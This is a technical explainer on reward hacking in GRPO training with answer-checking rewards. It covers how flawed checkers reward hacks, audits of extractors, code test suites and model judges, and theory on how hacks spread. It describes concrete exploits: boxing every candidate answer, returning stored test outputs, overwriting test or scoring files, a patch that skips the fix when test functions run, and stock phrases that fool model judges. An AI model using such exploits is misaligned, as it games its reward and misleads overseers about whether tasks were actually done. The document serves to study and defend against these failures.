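# Reward hacking of answer-checking rewards: extraction exploits, and masking and filtering defences in GRPO

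## How answer-checking rewards and GRPO work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, a program checks the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. Nobody has to rate the answers by hand. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are now built with RLVR. The method is usually used with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that uses the rewards to update the model.

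The checker, which many papers call a verifier, has bugs like any other software. A hack is a response that the checker accepts although it fails the intended task. The training algorithm receives no information about success except the reward, so it treats a hack the same as a correct answer. A model that happens on a repeatable kind of hack can learn to produce it routinely. The measured reward then rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. Engineers have tried to prevent it by masking parts of a response from the update, filtering out suspect responses, and strengthening the checker. How much each defence can achieve, and whether it keeps working as training continues, depends on the mechanics of a single training step.

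### One training step

The step begins with a prompt, such as one in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) that asks for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The training program stores the reference answer, 4, with the prompt but does not show it to the model.

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses from this distribution. Each response is a complete output, including the reasoning, and the responses differ because sampling is random. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16, with 32 questions in each step.

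The next step, answer extraction, finds the final answer in the response. A response may contain thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but only a few state the answer. DeepSeek-AI required the model to give the answer in a fixed format, such as a box. *Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe that gave RLVR its name, used a looser rule for the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K dataset and took the last number in the response.

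The checker then compares the extracted answer with the reference. It may match strings, allow a numerical tolerance, or use computer algebra to establish that 1/2 equals 0.5. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which give the program inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The response gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Real training recipes often add to this. DeepSeek-AI, for example, added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. In mathematics, the usual check covers only the answer, so sound working and nonsense get the same reward if they end in the same answer.

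### The advantage

GRPO judges each response against the others in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of multiple answers to a single question. The quantity that carries the comparison is the advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, needs a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. The group mean does that job in GRPO at no such cost in memory.

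Suppose the program samples eight responses to the remainder problem. Two work out the answer and box 4. Five make mistakes and box a wrong number. The last does no working and boxes every number from 0 to 20. Suppose the checker accepts a response if any of its boxes matches the reference, a version of the bug that *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls contradiction blindness. The checker then accepts three of the eight responses, so the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. Each accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

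| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the checker had rejected the hack | Advantage without division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 | +0.625 |
| Hack | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 | +0.625 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.375 |

GRPO reinforces the hack exactly as much as a correct answer. The hack also lowers the advantages of the other responses in the group. If the checker had rejected it, each correct response would have had an advantage of +1.73, about a third more than it has now. The five incorrect responses that didn't hack the checker are penalised more, because they now fall further below the mean reward.

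When rewards are 0 or 1, a response's advantage depends only on whether it was accepted and on the share $p$ of responses accepted. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the advantage as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for an accepted response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a rejected one. Accepted responses therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If a problem is too hard for the policy and a hack is the only one of eight responses accepted, the hack gets +2.65, which is twice its advantage in the table and the same as a correct answer would get in its place.

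Dividing by the standard deviation causes part of this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that it gives extra weight to questions on which the responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean from $r_i$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says that GRPO's signal is strongest on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the one differing response in a 7–1 split, whose absolute advantage is 2.65, but not of the group as a whole, whose absolute advantages add up to 5.3, against 8 in an even split. Without the division the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division does give lopsided groups more weight relative to even ones, as Liu and colleagues describe. Dr. GRPO reduces the lone hack's advantage to +0.875, but it cannot separate a hack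 from a correct answer, and both still get +0.625 in the eight-response example.

When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. DAPO, another variant, discards such groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats all three algorithms as operations on the group's standard deviation, and proves that for right-or-wrong rewards this number is the size of the update. The standard deviation measures how much the checker's verdicts differ within the group, so eight accepted hacks have a standard deviation of zero, and the algorithm treats them the same as eight correct solutions.

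### The clipped objective and the KL penalty

The advantage sets the direction of the update. The update itself changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase the following objective, given here in the form of *DeepSeekMath*:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

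Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$, and $t$ counts through them. The ratio

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability that the policy now gives to token $y_{i,t}$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{i,<t}$, with the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that sampled the group. It starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The last term is a penalty $D_{i,t}$ with weight $\beta$.

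The advantage $A_i$ has no index $t$ because it is the same for every token of a response, so the update gives the tokens in the box and the tokens of the reasoning equal weight. The factor $1/|y_i|$ divides each response's weight evenly among its tokens. If a correct solution takes 200 tokens and the list of boxes takes 100, the two responses have equal total weight, but each token of the hack gets twice as much. Liu and colleagues identify this as a second bias of GRPO, which favours short responses among those accepted and penalises long responses less among those rejected. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

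Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. Mroueh shows that an accepted response brings no further gain once a token's ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and a rejected one brings none once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The limit resets with each new batch, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is then the latest policy, so clipping can at most slow a hack's growth. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability grew by a fifth at every step would go from 1% to 38% in twenty steps without being clipped. Some recipes hardly use clipping. The DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch, when the ratio is still 1, and DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage of training.

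The penalty works over a longer span. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the policy and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training started:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1.$$

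$D_{i,t}$ is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise, so penalising it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Differentiating $\beta D_{i,t}$ with respect to the token's log-probability gives a rough measure of this pull, $\beta(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$. For a token that has become three times as likely as under the reference model, the pull is 0.027 with DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04, and less than 0.001 with DeepSeek-AI's $\beta$ of 0.001. The push from the advantage in the eight-response example is 1.29. The balance changes only when nearly every response in the group earns the reward, because the advantages of the accepted responses then shrink towards zero. The penalty therefore probably affects where a drift ends more than whether it begins.

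The KL penalty has two further limits as a defence. First, it measures distance from the reference model regardless of correctness, so it penalises a new and valid method of solution as much as an equally unfamiliar hack, and it penalises a hack very little if the starting model already produces it often. Second, the reference model can change during training. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so any hack established by the time of a replacement would then have become part of the reference model's behaviour.

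### Origins, and the belief that rules are hard to game

GRPO and answer-checking rewards were developed separately. The DeepSeekMath run of February 2024 used GRPO with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. *Tulu 3*, in November 2024, replaced the reward model with a checking function and introduced the name RLVR, but trained with PPO. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can test. DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at scale in January 2025. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and others soon copied the approach.

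DeepSeek-AI used rules instead of neural reward models on reasoning tasks, partly because it had seen policies hack such models during large-scale training. It did use a neural reward model for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Others made stronger claims for rules. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey which held that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper that calls exact match unhackable. Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty. They reason that the penalty kept the policy producing the kinds of output on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker removes this concern.

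This argument is partly right, because comparing two integers stays just as reliable when the policy's style changes. But it extends to the whole reward only if the rest of the checker also works on outputs its programmer never imagined, such as a response with 21 boxes. Problems had already appeared in the first RLVR recipe, Tulu 3. As the team lowered the KL penalty, models moved further from their starting point and their average scores across evaluations usually fell. Part of that drop may come from forgetting other skills, but the team also showed over-optimisation on the instruction-following prompts, which Mroueh interprets as reward hacking.

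### Hacks, checker errors and reward hacking

Checker errors can be defined precisely by comparing two rewards for the same response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses $V(x,y)$ for the reward from the checker in use and $V^*(x,y)$ for the reward from a hypothetical checker that is always right. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts ($V=1$, $V^*=0$), and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects ($V=0$, $V^*=1$). False positives matter most for hacking because they reward bad behaviour, whereas false negatives withhold reward from good behaviour. Ray calls false positives silent, which is true in an ordinary run because the training log records the same 1 for them as for correct responses that the checker accepts.

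The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. In the eight-response example, the checker accepts one of the six wrong responses, so the rate is 17%. That hack is one of three accepted responses and receives a third of the positive advantage. Hacks can therefore receive a large share of the reward even when the false-positive rate is low, especially on hard problems where correct answers are scarce.

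Whether a response counts as correct depends on what the designer wants $V^*$ to mean. If the task is to give the right number, a lucky guess is correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the task includes valid reasoning, a right number reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. The term "hack" also depends on the intended task, and it doesn't imply intent. A response with an accidental error that is accepted because the checker's tolerance is too loose is a hack, just as the list of boxes is.

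Only some false positives endanger training. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the prompt and the response, as when a fault flips one verdict in twenty. They call it systematic if it depends on what the prompt and the response contain. A policy can learn to produce the feature that causes a systematic error, called the trigger, but it cannot learn to cause random errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if the trigger is writing out 21 boxes and the policy does this once in a billion samples, the flaw in the checker will almost certainly stay unused. If the policy does it once in a thousand, a run that samples 512 responses per step will soon include one. Ray notes that the policy can learn the exploit without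 access to the checker's source code, because repeated reward feedback is enough.

The standard formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

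$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A change of policy can improve the measured reward and worsen the true one. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more measured reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

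Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. One false positive is enough to make an answer checker hackable. Suppose one policy gives a correct, accepted answer half the time and a wrong, rejected one otherwise, so it scores 0.5 on both $V$ and $V^*$. A second policy always gives the same wrong answer that the checker accepts, so it scores 1 on $V$ and 0 on $V^*$. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

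Almost every real checker is hackable in this sense, but the definition doesn't separate dangerous checkers from harmless ones, because it covers only whether the policy could change in a bad direction, not whether training will change it that way. Showing that reward hacking has happened in a training run requires evidence over time that the checker's reward rose while an independent measure of the task stalled or fell. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which counts a run as reward hacking only when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. This excludes a run that merely stops improving, even though it may have wasted most of its computation on hacks.

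### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the reward: the reference answer, the extraction, the check itself, and access that lets the policy alter the check.

A reference answer can be wrong, or it can be only one of several correct answers. If the stored answer to the remainder problem were 16, every correct response would get a reward of 0, and any response that reached 16 by mistake would get 1. Better comparison of responses with the reference can't fix this. But the error affects only one prompt, so a policy that learns to output 16 there gains nothing on other prompts unless the wrong references share a pattern.

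Exploits of extraction errors transfer more easily between problems. Ray's catalogue of simple bugs includes a rule that accepts the first number anywhere in a response and one that accepts an answer without the required marker. A rule that takes the last number can also fail. If a correct response ends by saying that the result was checked in 2 ways, the rule extracts 2 as the answer. The list of 21 boxed answers exploits an extraction error, and the same list would earn a reward on any problem whose answer is a small whole number, so many prompts can reinforce the trick at once.

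The check itself can be too strict or too loose. A string match may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and a generous tolerance accepts a wrong value close to the right one. In code, a test suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, so a program that returns stored outputs for exactly those inputs passes. Ray also describes a checker that accepts printed text as proof, so printing the expected output is enough to pass. Gupta and Joshi report language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Audits have measured how often each kind of checker wrongly accepts or rejects answers.

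A different weakness arises when a policy that works as a coding agent has write permission on the files that hold the tests or the scoring script. It can then overwrite them so that the check accepts whatever it submits. Skalse and colleagues class this as reward tampering, a special case of reward hacking in which the agent corrupts the process that generates the reward. A stricter comparison doesn't help, because the policy can replace that too. The check has to run somewhere the policy cannot write.

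## Audits of answer checkers and test suites

To audit a checker, researchers run it on a fixed set of responses, without training a model, and count how often its verdicts are wrong. They establish by some other means which responses are correct. Audits usually report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. Both measures depend on where the responses come from. A checker that is accurate on a model's ordinary output may fail on unusual ways of writing the same answers, or on wrong answers from an attacker looking for flaws to exploit.

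### Extracting the answer

The strictest extraction rules require a marker. A tag rule returns the text between an opening and a closing answer tag, and returns nothing if the tags are missing. A box rule looks for a boxed expression, and if there are several, the code must take the first, the last or all of them. Taking the last suits models that reason at length, because such a model may box 16 and then correct it to a boxed 4, and a first-box rule would grade the 16. Looser rules, such as Tulu 3's last-number rule, need no marker. Another of these accepts any response that contains the reference number.

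A program can also chain several rules. The one in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) takes the last box, looks for an "answer is" phrase if there is no box, and takes the last non-empty line if there is neither. The fallbacks accept correct answers that lack a box, but they also let a response earn the reward without following the required format.

The choice of rule matters most when a response offers more than one answer. Here is a constructed response to the earlier remainder problem, whose reference answer is 4:

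> Powers of 46 divided by 21 leave remainders 4, 16 and 1 in turn, so the answer is $\boxed{4}$, $\boxed{16}$ or $\boxed{1}$.

The working shown is correct, but the response lists every possibility without calculating where the 925th power falls in the cycle.

| Extraction rule | Extracted | Verdict | Verdict with the boxes in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text inside an answer tag | nothing | rejected | rejected |
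| First number in the text | 46 | rejected | rejected |
| First box | 4 | accepted | rejected |
| Last box | 1 | rejected | accepted |
| Last number in the text | 1 | rejected | accepted |
| Any box | 4, 16, 1 | accepted | accepted |
| Reference number anywhere | 4 | accepted | accepted |

If a policy boxes all three candidates in random order, the first-box and last-box rules each accept a third of its lists. Boxing one candidate at random would succeed equally often, so the reward under these rules doesn't favour listing. The any-box rule accepts every list, so listing earns the reward three times as often as guessing. The first-box and last-box rules still don't penalise a list if the box they check happens to contain the right number. Rejecting every response whose boxes contain different answers would penalise such lists, but it would also reject honest corrections.

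Gupta and Joshi report a related shortcut from training on inductive-logic problems. The checker tested only the predicted labels, and one model enumerated labels on up to 74% of hard tasks instead of working out the rule behind them.

A small open testbed measured how often three extractors go wrong on ordinary output, using 500 responses to GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each response and recorded the answer it gave. Haiku agreed with a human labeller on 48 of the 50 responses they both labelled. By Haiku's labels, 140 of the 500 responses were correct and 360 were wrong.

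| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 5 | 12 |
| Answer tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 2 | 96 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is a poor guide to hacking because it gives equal weight to wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses. The tag rule has by far the worst F1 but accepted the fewest wrong responses. It scored badly mainly because the untrained model often left out the tags. The rule that searches the whole text has a reasonably good F1, but 30% of the responses it accepted were wrong, because the right number appeared somewhere in the working.

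The same testbed shows why the reward and the measure of success should use different code. When GRPO training rewarded only the presence of the tags, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 steps, while accuracy by the last-number rule fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The checker made no mistakes, but it did not check the answer, so the reward log alone would have shown a perfect result.

Training with a reward for correct answers inside tags raised the score on that reward from 0.100 to 0.270, but the share of responses that used the tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among responses with tags, the share that was correct rose only from 24% to 30%, so about two thirds of the gain came from formatting. These are single runs of a very small model, and the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

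### Normalising and comparing

Xin's study of groups compares extracted answers with the reference under four rules of increasing tolerance. The strict rule requires identical strings. The loose rule first removes differences in spacing and between equivalent LaTeX commands. The numeric rule parses both sides as numbers and allows a relative difference of $10^{-4}$. The flexible rule also parses fractions, treats 50% and 0.5 as equal, and ignores the order of items in a list, set or tuple. Computer algebra goes further and can match $x(x+1)$ with $x^2+x$.

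Each step accepts correct answers that the previous one rejects, but tolerance can also let in wrong ones. For example, ignoring order is right for the solutions of an equation, but it would accept (2, 1) for the point (1, 2) if applied to coordinates.

For the same study, people labelled 5,556 responses, a sample that deliberately over-represented disagreements between the rules. The strict rule agreed with the human labels on 75.9% of the sample and the loose rule on 89.5%. The numeric rule agreed on 98.2% of the responses it could judge, but it could judge only 30.9%, because many answers are not plain numbers. Two people labelled 200 responses and agreed on all of them, which Xin calls higher agreement than one would expect for a task with borderline cases, so the human labels may be less reliable than they look.

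In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoids slow hand-labelling by constructing the test cases. Xin rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rewrites do change the value, for example by adding 1, so any acceptance is a false positive. Two of the four checkers audited are configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source library.

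| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser of the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50% of failures) | none |
| Cascade: string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Parsing crashes (all failures) | all, for references of 10,000 or more |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93%) | none |
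| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74%) | none |

Both Math-Verify configurations accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. Such faults are easy to fix and suggest that much of the lost recall has little to do with hard mathematics.

The 53.8% and 95.2% figures are not directly comparable, because the audit scores each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. The two Math-Verify configurations disagree on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, but more than a quarter of those pairs use forms that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to read. Such differences appear less often in ordinary responses. When Xin recomputed GRPO advantages under the strict, loose, numeric and flexible rules, switching from one rule to another changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

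The off-by-one error occurs in the cascade, which Xin included as a reference design, and comes from the same relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$. For a reference answer of 10,000, the answer 10,001 differs by exactly one part in ten thousand and passes. For a reference answer of 1,000,000, anything within 100 passes. A policy can't exploit this on problems with small answers, and it gains little from deliberately missing a large answer by one. Approximation is the more plausible exploit. Rounding to five significant figures never causes a relative error above $5\times10^{-5}$, so the cascade would accept an answer rounded this way even when the problem asks for an exact large integer.

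Rule checkers for mathematics mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, though the cascade is an exception. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule checkers on a strong reasoning model's responses to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. All three checkers had precision above 99%. Their average recall was 86% overall and 78% on Skywork-OR1, a dataset of harder problems. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 86% to 93% for average recall, and 35% to 58% for general science questions.

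Precision depends partly on how often the model is right, so high precision can make these checkers look safer than they are. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems and the checker has recall of 0.86 and precision of 0.99. It then accepts 688 correct responses and about 7 wrong ones, which is 3.5% of the 200 wrong responses. If the model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, the same acceptance rates would give an average of 0.86 correct acceptances and about 3.5 wrong ones per hundred attempts, for a precision of about 20%. GRPO gives its largest advantages to accepted responses on such rarely solved problems.

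### Test suites for code

Test suites tend to fail in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. The programming benchmark MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, drew 16 programs per task from an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and called a task leaky to the extent that programs passing the original tests failed the extra ones. The pooled rate was 15.30%, or 13.71% after removing known artefacts of the test suites. This appears to be a share of accepted programs, so it is not directly comparable with a false-positive rate, which is a share of wrong programs. The leaks were concentrated in a minority of tasks, and 143 of the 216 tasks with enough data showed none.

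The extra tests can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during later training but failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% (interval 36.4% to 60.5%) were wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, required a particular convention or timed out. Passing a short suite but failing a longer one is therefore weak evidence that a particular program is wrong.

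In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) audited tests for larger programs, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source project, and a patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 received the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Its patches passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch was the reference fix or equivalent to it. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

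The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the rate to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, and to 32.0% when it did not see the excerpt from the reference fix. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. It also includes patches that may be legitimate alternatives. If a hack must differ from the reference on an input described in the bug report, the three rates drop to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%. Some patches are clearly hacks, such as one that inspected the call stack and skipped the fix only when particular test functions were running.

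Attackers set out to cheat, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a coding agent doing ordinary work gets a wrong patch accepted. Rajan also examined data used to fine-tune the agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, looking at 873 patches that had passed the tests but were not identical to the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a model reviewing the differences classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. Reviews by other models gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the cases.

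Adding tests does not always improve a test suite. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote tests meant to close the gaps, but the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. Using these tests as a reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes. Huang and colleagues gave several models the responses that Math-Verify had not marked correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general reasoning model, identified 59% of the correct responses among them on average, with precision of 0.79. The best model fine-tuned for checking identified 86%, with precision of 0.90.

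Model judges introduce a new kind of false positive. In Gupta and Joshi's audit on the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Other judges mostly err by rejecting correct responses; one reward model rejected 39.2% of them and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

Some false positives come from responses that don't attempt an answer. Zhao and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, gave judges responses consisting only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, such as "Thought Process:". The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Another study in the survey searched the judges' output distributions for tokens that trigger false positives, and got rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of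 judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because the search could use tokens that a policy would hardly ever write. When realistic tokens were added to a response, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for judges based on Qwen or Gemma.

Huang and colleagues found that simple patterns such as garbled text easily fooled judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, whether or not the judges had been fine-tuned for checking. Judges that output a verdict directly were much more robust.

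A stock phrase is far easier to exploit than a gap in one task's tests, because it works on every prompt and reasoning models already often begin their responses with it.

### Errors shared within a group

Error rates also don't show how errors cluster. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, which share a reference answer and often format their answers the same way. For example, Math-Verify's plain-expression configuration rejects 1/2 when it is written as `\dfrac{1}{2}`. If the policy usually writes fractions this way, the checker can mark a whole group of correct responses wrong.

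Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and the checker wrongly rejects 20% of correct responses. If the errors are independent, it rejects all eight about once in 390,000 groups. Far more often it rejects one or two, and GRPO then pushes the policy away from those correct responses. If the checker always gives all eight the same verdict, it rejects the entire group one time in five. The advantages are then zero, so the group provides no learning signal but doesn't push the policy away from correct responses.

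Xin measured the clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is zero when errors fall independently of the group and 1 when each group is either all errors or none. The estimate was 0.530. A standard formula from survey sampling converts it into the number of independent responses that would carry as much information about the checker's errors:

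$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.530}=1.70.$$

The correlation between errors within a group varied with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with a unit in text and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. So although spacing causes many of the rejections in Xin's other audit, it does little to make errors in the same group coincide.

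The 0.530 figure probably overstates the checker's responsibility. Responses to a hard prompt tend to fail together under any checker, and Xin does not separate difficulty from answer form. The calculation also uses checker verdicts and reference answers, not the human labels, and the paper doesn't explain how it distinguishes wrong rejections from deserved ones in unlabelled groups. The paper also finds that about 65% of groups had identical rewards throughout, against the 9% or 10% expected if every prompt were equally hard, but differences in difficulty could account for much of that gap even with a perfect checker.

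### What a fixed set cannot show

A false-positive rate is an average over the wrong responses in the test set. Sort these into types, let $q_j$ be the share of type $j$, and let $a_j$ be the probability that the checker accepts that type. The rate is then

$$\text{FPR}=\sum_j q_j a_j.$$

An audit measures this sum for one set of shares, but training changes the shares. Suppose a checker accepts every wrong response that is a list of boxes and rejects all other wrong responses. If one wrong response in a thousand is such a list, the audit measures a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If training then raises the share of lists to 90% of wrong responses, the same checker has a false-positive rate of 90%.

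Comparisons between models suggest that such shifts matter. Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi also report that the share of wrong responses rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. Neither result comes from following a single policy through training, and Gupta and Joshi note that such direct measurements are missing.

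Small samples can also miss rare triggers. A sample of sixteen responses per task has a more than 98% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in a thousand responses, although a training run would soon sample it. Zhang points out that when only four of a task's samples pass the original tests and none is a false positive, the true share of false positives among accepted programs could still be as high as 60%.

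Attack-based audits find triggers that ordinary sampling misses, but they don't show whether the policy would produce them. Rajan's main attacker saw part of the reference fix, which a policy in training does not see. But the attacker submitted at most three patches per task, while a policy gets many thousands of attempts with feedback after each.

Fixed-set audits can still be useful when the policy's behaviour changes little during training. In Zhang's experiment, each task's leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewards that later went to false positives. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and testing model judges separately with adversarial inputs.

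## What theory says about the growth of hacks

An audit measures the checker's error rates on one set of responses. Predicting how those errors will affect training requires a model of how the checker's verdicts change the policy. The simplest models assume that errors occur at random, with a probability that depends only on whether the response is correct.

### Random errors and the index J

Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate. The checker accepts a correct response with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. With $V$ for the checker's reward and $V^*$ for the true reward, as before, one equation covers both cases:

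$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V^*]=\text{FPR}+(1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,V^*.$$

The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

Statisticians call this number Youden's index (unrelated to the training objective $J(\theta)$). It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

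Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to a GRPO run. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. If $b$ is the share of wrong responses to a prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate, then $b$ changes at the rate

$$\dot b=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

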